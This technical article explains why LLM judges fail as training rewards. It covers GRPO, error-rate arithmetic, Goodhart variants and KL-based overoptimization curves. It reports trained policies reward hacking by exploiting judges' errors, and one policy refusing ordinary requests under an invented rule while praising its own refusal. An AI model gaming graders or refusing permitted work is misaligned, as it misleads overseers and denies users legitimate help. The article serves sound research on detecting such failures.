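# Why LLM judges fail faster as training rewards than as evaluators

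## Two uses of the same LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a question and an answer and returns a grade, a verdict or a preference. Developers use such judges in two ways. As an evaluator, a judge scores existing answers so that people can compare the models that wrote them. As a reward, it scores a model's answers during training, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The same judge, with the same weights and prompt, can serve both uses. However, a judge that agrees closely with a trusted standard on a test set can stop agreeing with it once a model trains on the judge's grades.

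### Why developers train on a judge's grades

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare a competition mathematics answer with an answer key or run tests on code. Most other work can't be checked this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research as examples of these "fuzzy" tasks, and they point out that even code should be maintainable as well as pass its tests. Human graders can judge some of this work, but a single attempt by an AI agent can now run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which is too much for people to grade at the pace of training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect today's models to supply the rewards for the next generation, a method usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

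DeepSeek, a large Chinese laboratory, uses simple rules and test cases to score whatever is easy to verify, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its V4 models. A language model grades the other answers with the help of rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, $r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$, where $s$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ to question $x$ on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. The judge in *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to research questions with search tools, gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. An answer that scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1 would get 4 points out of 6.

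Developers have sometimes chosen a judge for training because it did well in an evaluation. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, or 89.6 with a majority vote over six samples, and gives this as the reason for using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. According to *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), RewardBench and similar benchmarks check whether a judge ranks a good answer above a bad one when both are supplied in advance. In training, the judge grades answers written by the model being trained, which changes in response to the grades.

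### One judge in both jobs

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same judges as both evaluators and training rewards. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, fine-tuned open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to grade answers from 0 to 9. They checked these judges against a gold standard, the grades of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. An answer key or an exact checker can also serve as the gold standard where one exists. A stronger judge only approximates the truth and can itself be wrong.

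The 14-billion-parameter judge gives its grade directly, without first writing out any reasoning. As an evaluator, it graded a fixed test set of 738 examples, using answers that a pool of other language models had written earlier. Its agreement with the gold standard was 87.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. If this judge overrates answers with, say, confident openings, that bias lowers its agreement somewhat on the answers that open that way. The loss would be about the same if it graded the set again, because the answers don't change.

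Liu and colleagues then used the judge's grade as the reward for training three small chat models. The model in training is the policy, and each answer sampled from it during training is a rollout. For every instruction, the policy wrote eight rollouts, the judge graded them, and the training program shifted the policy toward the ones with high grades. The shifted policy then wrote the next rollouts. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps with 1,024 answers per step, so the longest runs produced more than 1.2 million graded answers, compared with 738 in the evaluation. The judge's grade had become a proxy reward, a score that training maximizes in place of the quality people want. By the end, every policy trained on a judge of this direct-grading type showed severe reward hacking when measured by the gold standard, whatever the judge's size. The policies had raised their grades by exploiting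 the judge's errors instead of answering better.

### What a single training step does with an error

Liu et al. and DeepSeek both train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares each answer with the others written for the same question. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the judge accepts three (reward 1) and rejects five (reward 0). The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each accepted answer about +1.3 and each rejected one about −0.8. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of the accepted answers somewhat more probable and those of the rejected answers somewhat less. GRPO limits how far one update can go, and the adjusted policy writes the next batch of answers.

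If one of the three accepted answers is wrong, it is a false positive and earns the same +1.3 as the two correct ones. If one of the five rejected answers is right, it is a false negative, and the update pushes the policy away from it. With both errors, five of the eight answers are wrong and the judge has accepted one of them, so its false positive rate is 20%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) catalogs such errors by judges that check rubrics. In one common type, a criterion has two requirements and the judge gives full credit to an answer that meets only one.

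If the judge scores all eight answers one point too high, the average also rises by one point and the update stays the same, even though the judge would do poorly in an evaluation of its absolute grades. The harmful errors are those that raise one answer above the others for a bad reason. Over many steps, the policy produces more of whatever the judge wrongly prefers, whereas the answers in a test set don't depend on the judge's preferences.

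Best-of-n sampling is a milder way to optimize against the same judge. A program samples n answers from a model and keeps the one the judge grades highest. The judge has no influence when n = 1, but when n = 100 the selected answer may be either the best of the hundred or the one that benefits most from the judge's errors. The model's weights don't change, so the same model answers the next question.

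### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over answers sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

A made-up case shows the size of the numbers. Say the starting model opens 10% of its answers with the claim that the solution is certainly correct, and training raises this share to 50% and changes nothing else. The divergence is

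$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx 0.80-0.29=0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

If the starting model uses the opening in one answer in ten, raising that share to 90% requires a KL divergence of about 1.76 nats from the starting model, and raising it to 100% requires ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the model had used the opening in only one answer in a thousand, making it universal would require 6.9 nats. Training can therefore turn a habit that the starting model already shows now and then into a rule with only a small KL divergence.

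Many training programs discourage this movement with a KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes the training objective as the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is normally the starting model. Shan and Shao give it as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the penalty per nat. That penalty is the same whether the policy moves toward better answers or toward answers that fool the judge.

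### What "fail" and "faster" mean

A judge fails as a reward when its grades stop tracking the gold standard on the answers the policy currently writes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind post. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge, whose weights did not change during training. The judge graded every rollout eight times, and the average was the reward. In the judge-trained runs, they used the answer key only for measurement. Kenton and colleagues count a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient as reward hacking. The coefficient is 1 when the judge's verdicts match the key exactly and 0 when they are no better than chance.

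Using new questions does not protect against this kind of failure. Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training questions and badly on new ones. In overoptimization, the policy's scores from the judge rise on new questions too, while its scores on the gold standard fall. Consistent with this, most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with direct-grading judges reached the maximum grade of 9 on held-out instructions.

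So the check has to come from something other than the judge, but some published work doesn't do this. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, both as the reward judge and as the judge on all four of its benchmarks, so a policy that had learned to exploit this model could use the same exploit on the benchmarks. The evaluation in *Rubricon* (2026) is partly independent. Experts wrote the rubrics for its 500 held-out medical prompts, but the model that applies them also scored the rollouts in training. Neither design shows that hacking took place, but both are poorly suited to detecting it.

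Researchers can test the claim that judges fail faster as rewards than as evaluators if they have an independent gold standard. They first measure a frozen judge's agreement with the gold standard on answers from the starting model. They then train a policy on the judge's grades and, at intervals, measure agreement again on new answers from the policy. If the claim is true, agreement will drop during training, even though it would have held if the judge had graded the same number of answers from models with no exposure to it. If agreement holds throughout training, the claim is wrong for that judge.

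A drop in the judge's accuracy does not by itself show that the policy exploited the judge, because a more skilled policy may make subtler mistakes that a weak judge misses. For a fair comparison, the judge would also have to grade answers from a policy that reached similar skill by training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues used this kind of training to establish an upper bound on accuracy.

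"Faster" can mean that the grades stop tracking the gold standard after fewer graded outputs, fewer training steps, or fewer nats of KL divergence. These measures can rank the same runs differently. *MatrixReward* trains on 2,560 questions three times, with eight rollouts per question each time, over 480 steps. That is 128 rollouts per step, so fifty steps involve 6,400 graded answers, compared with at least 51,200 in fifty steps of the runs of Liu and colleagues. In the experiments that Lambert reviews, reinforcement learning uses roughly ten times as many nats as best-of-n to follow the same general curve, so a judge could appear to last longer under reinforcement learning only because that method uses more nats. Kenton and colleagues time the spread of some hacking behaviors as a percentage of the run, which shows the order of events within an experiment but does not allow speed to be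 compared across experiments.

### Three outcomes under one rising reward

"The judge got hacked" can describe quite different training runs. The invented figures below give the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct, at the start, middle and end of training.

| Outcome | Judge accepts | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Peak and decline | 50% → 70% → 90% | 50% → 60% → 45% |
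| Plateau | 50% → 70% → 90% | 50% → 50% → 50% |
| Lag | 50% → 70% → 90% | 50% → 57% → 65% |

Someone who saw only the judge's column could not tell these runs apart. When accuracy peaks and then declines, training first helps and then does harm, so stopping at the peak keeps the gain. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, which had a single policy and no opponent, accuracy rose early, peaked and then fell while the reward kept climbing, so finding the peak required the answer key.

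In a plateau, the judge's grades rise while the policy's accuracy stays flat. The judge may be accepting more wrong answers, or it may be accepting correct answers it used to reject, because the policy has learned to lay out its work in a form the judge can assess more accurately. Distinguishing these cases requires counting the judge's false positives and false negatives, because average grade and average accuracy don't separate the two kinds of error. Kenton and colleagues trained the policy in debate, with a critic arguing against each solution, and saw accuracy level off after an initial rise while reward kept going up. That plateau is weak evidence of hacking, because the judge's correlation with the answer key persisted much longer than in the baseline.

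A lag is the mildest of the three, since the model does improve and the judge only overstates the improvement. But an apparent lag can also be the early part of a peak and decline, in a run that stopped before the decline appeared. A rising gold score also shows real improvement only if the gold standard is sound. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, policies trained with judges that reason in writing before grading had gold scores that rose slowly for some 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. When the researchers read the outputs of one such policy, they found it refusing ordinary requests, citing an invented rule that forbade them, and praising its own refusal. The gold-standard judge had been giving these answers high scores.

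## Why training finds errors that a test set misses

The 14-billion-parameter judge that Liu and colleagues trained did well as an evaluator but badly as a reward, so the judge's errors must affect training differently from evaluation.

### Steady errors and moving errors

A judge that makes plenty of mistakes can still rank models correctly. Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly. Write TPR (true positive rate) for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and FPR for its false positive rate. The judge then reports

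$$\text{pass rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p).$$

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics against frozen judges. One judge had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.218 before training began. At those rates, a model that is right 50% of the time passes 50.9% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time passes 56.7%. The gap in pass rates is smaller than the gap in accuracy because each point of accuracy adds only TPR − FPR = 0.582 points to the pass rate, but the judge still ranks the two models correctly.

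Constant error rates don't necessarily ruin training either. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO with a judge whose error rates don't change. As long as TPR exceeds FPR, training in their equations reaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly. A gap of 0.5 between the two rates roughly doubles the number of steps. Because a run has a fixed budget, slower learning can mean a worse final model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, lists Rad and colleagues' results on Python programming with a gap of 0.3. The final scores were 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

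All of this depends on the FPR staying where it was. In Wang's runs, the FPR of the judge with the 0.218 later reached 0.54. If a policy's accuracy stays at 50% while the FPR makes that move, its pass rate climbs from 50.9% to 67%, and anyone who still assumed the old error rates would infer an accuracy of about 78%. Even a policy that got every question wrong would now pass 54% of the time, more than the starting model did. (The accuracies in these sums are invented, and the sums keep TPR at 0.80.)

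The judge's weights and prompt haven't changed, so the rise must come from the answers. An FPR is an average over many kinds of wrong answer. Suppose 80% of the starting model's wrong answers contain slips that the judge usually catches, and it accepts only 5% of these. The other 20% go wrong in the setup but read so fluently that the judge accepts 90% of them. The FPR is then 22%. A test set has a fixed mix of wrong answers, but training can shift the mix. If the fluent kind grows to 58% of the wrong answers, the FPR rises to 54%, even though the judge accepts the same share of each kind as before.

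Only some errors allow such a shift. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, among equally correct answers, it occurs regardless of what the question and answer contain. A policy cannot cause random errors, so their rate stays constant. The paper calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the question or answer, such as a keyword. The policy can change how often systematic errors occur.

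Systematic false negatives tend to slow training at first and then fade, as the policy mostly stops giving the answers that trigger them. Egashira and colleagues altered an exact arithmetic checker so that it rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false negative rate began near 100%, but a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving at arithmetic. A false positive instead becomes more common as training continues, as long as it earns more reward than the policy's other answers.

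Evaluations can suffer from uneven errors too. Suppose a model with 45% accuracy writes wrong answers so fluently that the judge's FPR on them is 0.35. The judge then passes about 55% of its answers and ranks it above the 50% model from the first example. Gupta and Joshi report a judge that, without a reference answer, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. A ranking of models that differ that much in skill deserves some suspicion, but the gap in the judge's error rates doesn't grow during an evaluation.

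### How rare errors turn up

The fluent mistakes above are common enough to show up in a test set. Training also finds much rarer errors. If the policy produces an exploit with probability q on each rollout, the exploit appears about qN times in N rollouts.

Liu and colleagues used a batch size of 1,024 and drew eight answers per instruction. If the batch size is the number of answers, their longest runs, at 1,200 steps, produced the 1.2 million graded answers mentioned earlier. If it is the number of instructions, each step produced 8,192 answers and 1,200 steps produced about 9.8 million. The expected counts below use the larger total and compare it with their test set of 738 answers.

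| Probability per answer (q) | In 738 test answers | In one training step | In 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 82 | 98,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.8 | 980 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000007 | 0.00008 | 0.1 |

An exploit with q = 1 in 10,000 appears about once per training step, while the test set has roughly a 7% chance of containing an example. One example would also be easy to miss, because a single misjudged answer in 738 changes the error rate by only 0.14 percentage points. With q = 1 in 100 million, the exploit appears about once in 12,000 steps, ten times the length of the longest run, so it would be unlikely to appear in either the test set or training.

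A judge that holds up in a small trial run could still fail in a large one just because the large run samples more answers. Wang's runs used 64 rollouts per step, or 9,600 in 150 steps, which is enough to expect about one appearance of the 1-in-10,000 exploit.

These counts treat q as fixed, but it changes during training. A policy may reach a very rare exploit through intermediate behaviors that are each fairly common. A starting model would hardly ever write the elaborate refusals that fooled the gold-standard judge of Liu and colleagues, but it does refuse sometimes. If the judge scores a refusal that cites a rule slightly higher than a bare refusal, training can build up the elaborate version step by step. In the model of Rad and colleagues, however, training only redistributes probability among behaviors that the starting model already has, so a behavior with zero probability stays at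 zero. A language model gives almost no output a probability of exactly zero, but in practice a behavior with a probability of 1 in 100 million won't emerge either, unless training can reach it through more common behaviors.

### From one accepted answer to a habit

Once an exploit has appeared, its reinforcement depends on the other answers in its group. For a judge that only accepts (r = 1) or rejects (r = 0), *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the advantage, the standardized reward that scales the update, as

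$$A=\frac{r-a}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}},$$

where a is the share of answers that the judge accepts. If it accepts one answer in a group of eight, a = 1/8 and that answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65.

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

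(The table uses the population standard deviation. Programs that use the sample standard deviation get 2.47 in the first row.)

An exploit therefore gains most where honest attempts fail. On a hard question, where the judge rejects seven honest answers and accepts the exploit, the exploit's advantage is +2.65. On an easy question, where six of the seven honest answers also pass, its advantage is +0.38, one seventh as much. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then 0.875 and 0.125, which have the same ratio.

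A correct answer that is the only accepted one in its group also gets +2.65, so the formula itself does not reward exploits more than correct answers. The difference comes from how often each kind of answer turns up. If the policy can solve a question once in a thousand tries but can bluff the judge once in fifty, training will reinforce the bluff about twenty times as often as the solution. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments where the policy could alter the program that checked it, hacking succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

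When a judge gives finer grades, a smaller bias can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues used the expected value of the judge's 0-to-9 grade as the reward, so rewards could differ by fractions of a point. Suppose seven answers get 7.0 and the eighth, which opens with a phrase the judge slightly favors, gets 7.1. The standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it gives the eighth answer an advantage of 2.65 again, the same as if it had scored 9 and the others 0. A bias of a tenth of a point would barely lower the judge's agreement on a test set, but in training it can determine the whole update for that question if nothing else separates the answers.

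When the judge accepts all eight answers (bottom row of the first column), every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Egashira and colleagues saw this happen across a whole run with a checker that accepted approximate answers to arithmetic problems. The checker's FPR rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and training stalled at a lower accuracy than training with a correct checker reaches.

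Between the first appearance and that saturation, an exploit can spread quickly. Rad and colleagues describe an idealized update in which each behavior's probability is multiplied by $e^{\eta A}$ and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, where η is the step size. If the exploit's advantage exceeds that of the other answers by a constant Δ, its odds after t steps are

$$\text{odds}_t=\text{odds}_0\cdot e^{\eta\Delta t}.$$

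The odds grow exponentially. With ηΔ = 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, they rise by 22% per step. An exploit that starts in one answer in 100 reaches half of all answers in 23 steps, and one that starts in one answer in 10,000 takes 46, only twice as long. For the first 23 of those 46 steps, fewer than one answer in 100 shows the rarer exploit, so someone who reads a few dozen rollouts would probably not see it.

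The formula underestimates how long a rare exploit takes to become common. It describes an update with a KL penalty toward the previous policy, and it holds the advantages constant. In Rad and colleagues' equations for plain GRPO, probabilities near zero move much more slowly. If the judge accepts only the exploit, an exploit that starts a hundred times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common, compared with twice as long under the formula. Neither the formula nor these equations distinguish an exploit from a correct answer. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that GRPO with a yes-or-no reward and a KL penalty ends with a higher probability of success than the reference model had. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof holds for any such reward, so "success" means whatever the judge accepts.

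Still, some exploits appear during training but never become common. Egashira and colleagues repeated their arithmetic training with many different three-token triggers, each time making the checker accept any answer that contained the trigger. The outcome depended on how common the trigger was at the start and on whether answers containing it tended to be right, measured by their average advantage under the correct checker. Among triggers that went with wrong answers, common ones made accuracy collapse, while rarer ones tended to become even rarer and did no damage.

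Competition from honest answers is a likely reason. Training with a correct checker raises accuracy on these problems from about 20% to 90%, so honest answers were improving fast. As they fill the groups, the exploit's advantage falls toward 0.38 and then to zero. This protection would be missing on a task where the policy makes little honest progress. The candidates also came from sequences that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's answers, hundreds of times more often than the 1-in-10,000 exploit, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare exploits.

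The same experiments give a reason not to rely on a low initial FPR. One checker accepted wrong numbers within a certain distance above or below the right answer. Egashira and colleagues then halved this range by accepting only the wrong numbers above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial FPR but gave worse results, especially for one of the two models, probably because a one-sided range trains the policy to always overestimate or always underestimate.

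### Goodhart's law applied to a judge

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of this breakdown: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A single training run can show all four, but they don't all imply the same change in the gold score.

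In the regressional form, the proxy is the true goal plus noise. The answers with the highest grades are then partly good and partly lucky, much as the winner of a short quiz is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much this costs. Let X be an answer's true quality and Z the judge's error, independent of each other, both following a bell curve and both averaging zero. Among answers with grade $\hat{x}$, the average true quality is

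$$E[X\mid \hat{x}]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\;\hat{x}.$$

If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, the fraction is 0.8. Answers graded 2 points above average are really 1.6 points above average, and answers graded 4 points above are really 3.2 above. If the error has nine times the variance of quality, only a tenth of the apparent gain is real. Because the fraction is always positive, this kind of noise can make quality rise more slowly than the grade, but it can't make the gold score fall while the grade rises. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall in their experiments, and they conclude that the noise had a different shape or that another form of Goodhart's law applied.

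The shape of the error distribution matters because a judge's errors may be rare and very large. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge grades it perfectly except when an answer contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score. One answer in a thousand contains the phrase, regardless of its quality. Best-of-n then selects an answer whose true quality averages 1.5 when n = 10 and 2.3 when n = 100, but only about 1.4 when n = 1,000, because a pool that large contains the phrase more often than not. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error distribution (how often very large errors occur) determines whether heavy optimization of a measure is useless or harmful.

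Extremal failures happen when optimization produces outputs outside the range where anyone checked the judge. For example, longer answers may be better up to a few hundred words, so a judge that favors length looks accurate on ordinary answers. Training then produces answers of several thousand words, where the extra length is padding. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, attributes the danger to "optimizing too hard", which leads away from typical outputs. Gao and colleagues, who trained against a learned reward model instead of a prompted judge, thought extremal failure was the main reason their gold scores fell.

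A causal failure can occur even when the answers are ordinary. Suppose solutions that contain the sentence "Substituting back confirms the result" are usually correct, because a model tends to write it after actually checking. A judge that gives credit for the sentence does well on a test set. Training against that judge makes the sentence more probable without making the check more probable, so the sentence no longer predicts a correct solution. Best-of-n is less prone to this failure because it selects among answers from the unchanged model, which still tends to write the sentence after checking. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction between selecting existing cases and intervening to change them.

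Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of the adversarial form requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who set the measure. Whether a policy counts as such an agent depends on which of two cases is meant. In the first, the agent already has its own aims and acts knowing that someone will select on the measure. GRPO doesn't require this, because its update makes accepted answers more probable whether or not the policy has aims or represents the judge. In the second, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, the incentive itself changes the agent's goal, and they write the new goal as the old goal plus the measure. The name comes from a story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A policy with no goals of its own is the limiting case, where the old goal is zero and only the measure remains. This seems to describe most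 judge hacking better than the first case does. Selection on grades is enough to produce the invented rules and self-praise in Liu and colleagues' experiment, though they would look like deliberate deceit in a person.

A policy that can work out what a grader is likely to accept can find an exploit sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for a 1-in-10,000 accident. Its probability q of producing that exploit could be high from the first step, and the counts of expected appearances would then greatly overstate how long discovery takes. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

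### When evaluators fail too

If feedback makes a judge's errors grow, using the judge only for evaluation doesn't by itself prevent the problem, because people choose models, prompts and checkpoints by their scores. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 200 questions each, and every checkpoint has a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so even with a perfect checker the highest score will be around 66%, assuming the sampling errors are independent. Gao and colleagues treat this kind of overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

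New questions would expose that mistake, but not a bias in the judge. A team that tries fifty system prompts and keeps the one with the highest grades will tend to keep a prompt that brings out whatever the judge overrates. Training selects for the same thing, but with an update rule instead of people. The team's selection is much weaker, because choosing among fifty whole prompts is a coarser search than adjusting the weights with millions of graded answers. But over the years, teams could make many such choices using a popular benchmark.

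An evaluator can fail even when the policy it grades was never trained on its grades. Liu and colleagues tested one of their trained policies, which started from the small Llama-3.1-8B, on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, yet the policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons against the baseline model and ranked above much stronger systems. The exploit it had learned from its training judge also worked on GPT-4.1. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that makes this less surprising. Nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. A good test score for a judge therefore holds only for answers that nobody has optimized against that judge or one with similar errors.

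Rare exploits explain less than the discovery argument might suggest. Across Wang's 12 pairings of policy and judge, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training. On average, the policies closed 30% of the gap between that starting rate and 100% within 13 to 49 steps (roughly 800 to 3,200 rollouts), depending on the pairing. The accepted wrong answers were mostly ordinary solutions with an arithmetic slip or a mistaken setup, written fluently and confidently. Training could amplify these errors from the first batch, so the policies did not have to search for an exploit.

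A test set of 738,000 answers instead of 738 would contain the 1-in-10,000 exploit about 74 times, and a careful reader might notice it. But the measured FPR of the judge in the first example would still be about 0.218.

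## Overoptimization curves and the KL penalty

How much a judge's errors can grow in training depends partly on how far the policy moves from the starting model. Developers try to limit this movement with a KL penalty.

### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of this movement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using 2022 methods. Their proxies were reward models, language models that learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to output a single score. Human comparisons would have cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against the smaller reward models, using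 best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the large one.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, with the starting model's score set to zero:

$$R_{\text{bon}}=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d).$$

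The first formula is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. In both, the fitted coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. (This β is unrelated to the β of a KL penalty.) Setting the slope to zero gives a best-of-n peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a gain of β times that distance.

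For best-of-n, the number of samples, n, determines the divergence, which is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the best-of-n gold score after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it still predicted the score well.

The table uses made-up coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

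| KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 (peak, n ≈ 147) | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.66 (n ≈ 60,000) | 1.02 |
| 20 | −0.53 (n ≈ 1.3 billion) | 1.08 (peak) |
| 100 | out of reach | 0.47 |

These coefficients follow the pattern in the experiments, where reinforcement learning needed more nats than best-of-n but reached a somewhat higher peak.

 

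The speed of the decline depends on how quickly the divergence grows. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run with the coefficients in the table reaches 1 nat at step 100, it reaches the peak at about step 450. By step 1,000, it has lost more than half of its peak gain, while the proxy's score is still rising.

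Larger proxies had a smaller β, and for reinforcement learning a single α fitted all proxy sizes. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so a small decrease in β moves it a long way. Lowering β from 0.24 to 0.20 in the example shifts the peak from 20 nats to about 55 and raises its height from 1.08 to 1.48. Policy size made little difference to the peak's position, since a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion one, though Gao and colleagues compared only those two sizes.

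The formula also gives an estimate of how much a developer would gain by replacing the proxy during training. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a proxy retrained on fresh labels before each stage. Each stage gains $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta\ln(d/k))$, so the total is the original formula plus $\beta d\ln k$. Training against a frozen judge lacks this extra term. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same for every new proxy and that the stage distances add up to d, and the researchers did not test it.

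Curves of this shape also appear where no separate reward model exists. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization and two related methods, which train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, under seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and under loose constraints most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

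The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't show which of the two is right. These methods learn from a fixed set of comparisons and get no grades on their new answers, so a curve that peaks and then declines doesn't by itself prove that a policy kept exploiting a judge.

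### How much the judge's error can grow

A short calculation gives an upper limit on the damage at a given KL divergence. Let Z be the judge's grade minus the true grade, shifted to average zero over the starting model's answers, which removes any constant leniency. Assume that Z is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the starting model π₀, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, or precisely that $E_{\pi_0}[e^{tZ}]\le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every t.

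A standard inequality relates averages under two distributions. For any function f of the answer,

$$E_\pi[f]\le \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\ln E_{\pi_0}[e^{f}].$$

Put $f=tZ$ with t > 0, write K for the divergence, and divide by t:

$$E_\pi[Z]\le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives

$$E_\pi[Z]\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

At K = 0, the judge's average error on new answers stays the same however many answers it grades. After K nats of training, the average error can rise by up to σ√(2K). With σ = 1 point, that is 2 points after 2 nats and 4 points after 8 nats. The limit rises fastest at the start, by 1.41 points over the first nat and 0.59 over the second, so even a small KL divergence allows a sizable rise in error.

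Training can stay below this limit. A policy that moves 8 nats in a direction unrelated to the judge's errors leaves the average error unchanged. But optimization can come close to the limit when grades carry little information. If the grades were pure Gaussian noise, best-of-n with n = 1,000 would pick answers with an average error of 3.24σ, compared with a limit of 3.44σ at 5.9 nats.

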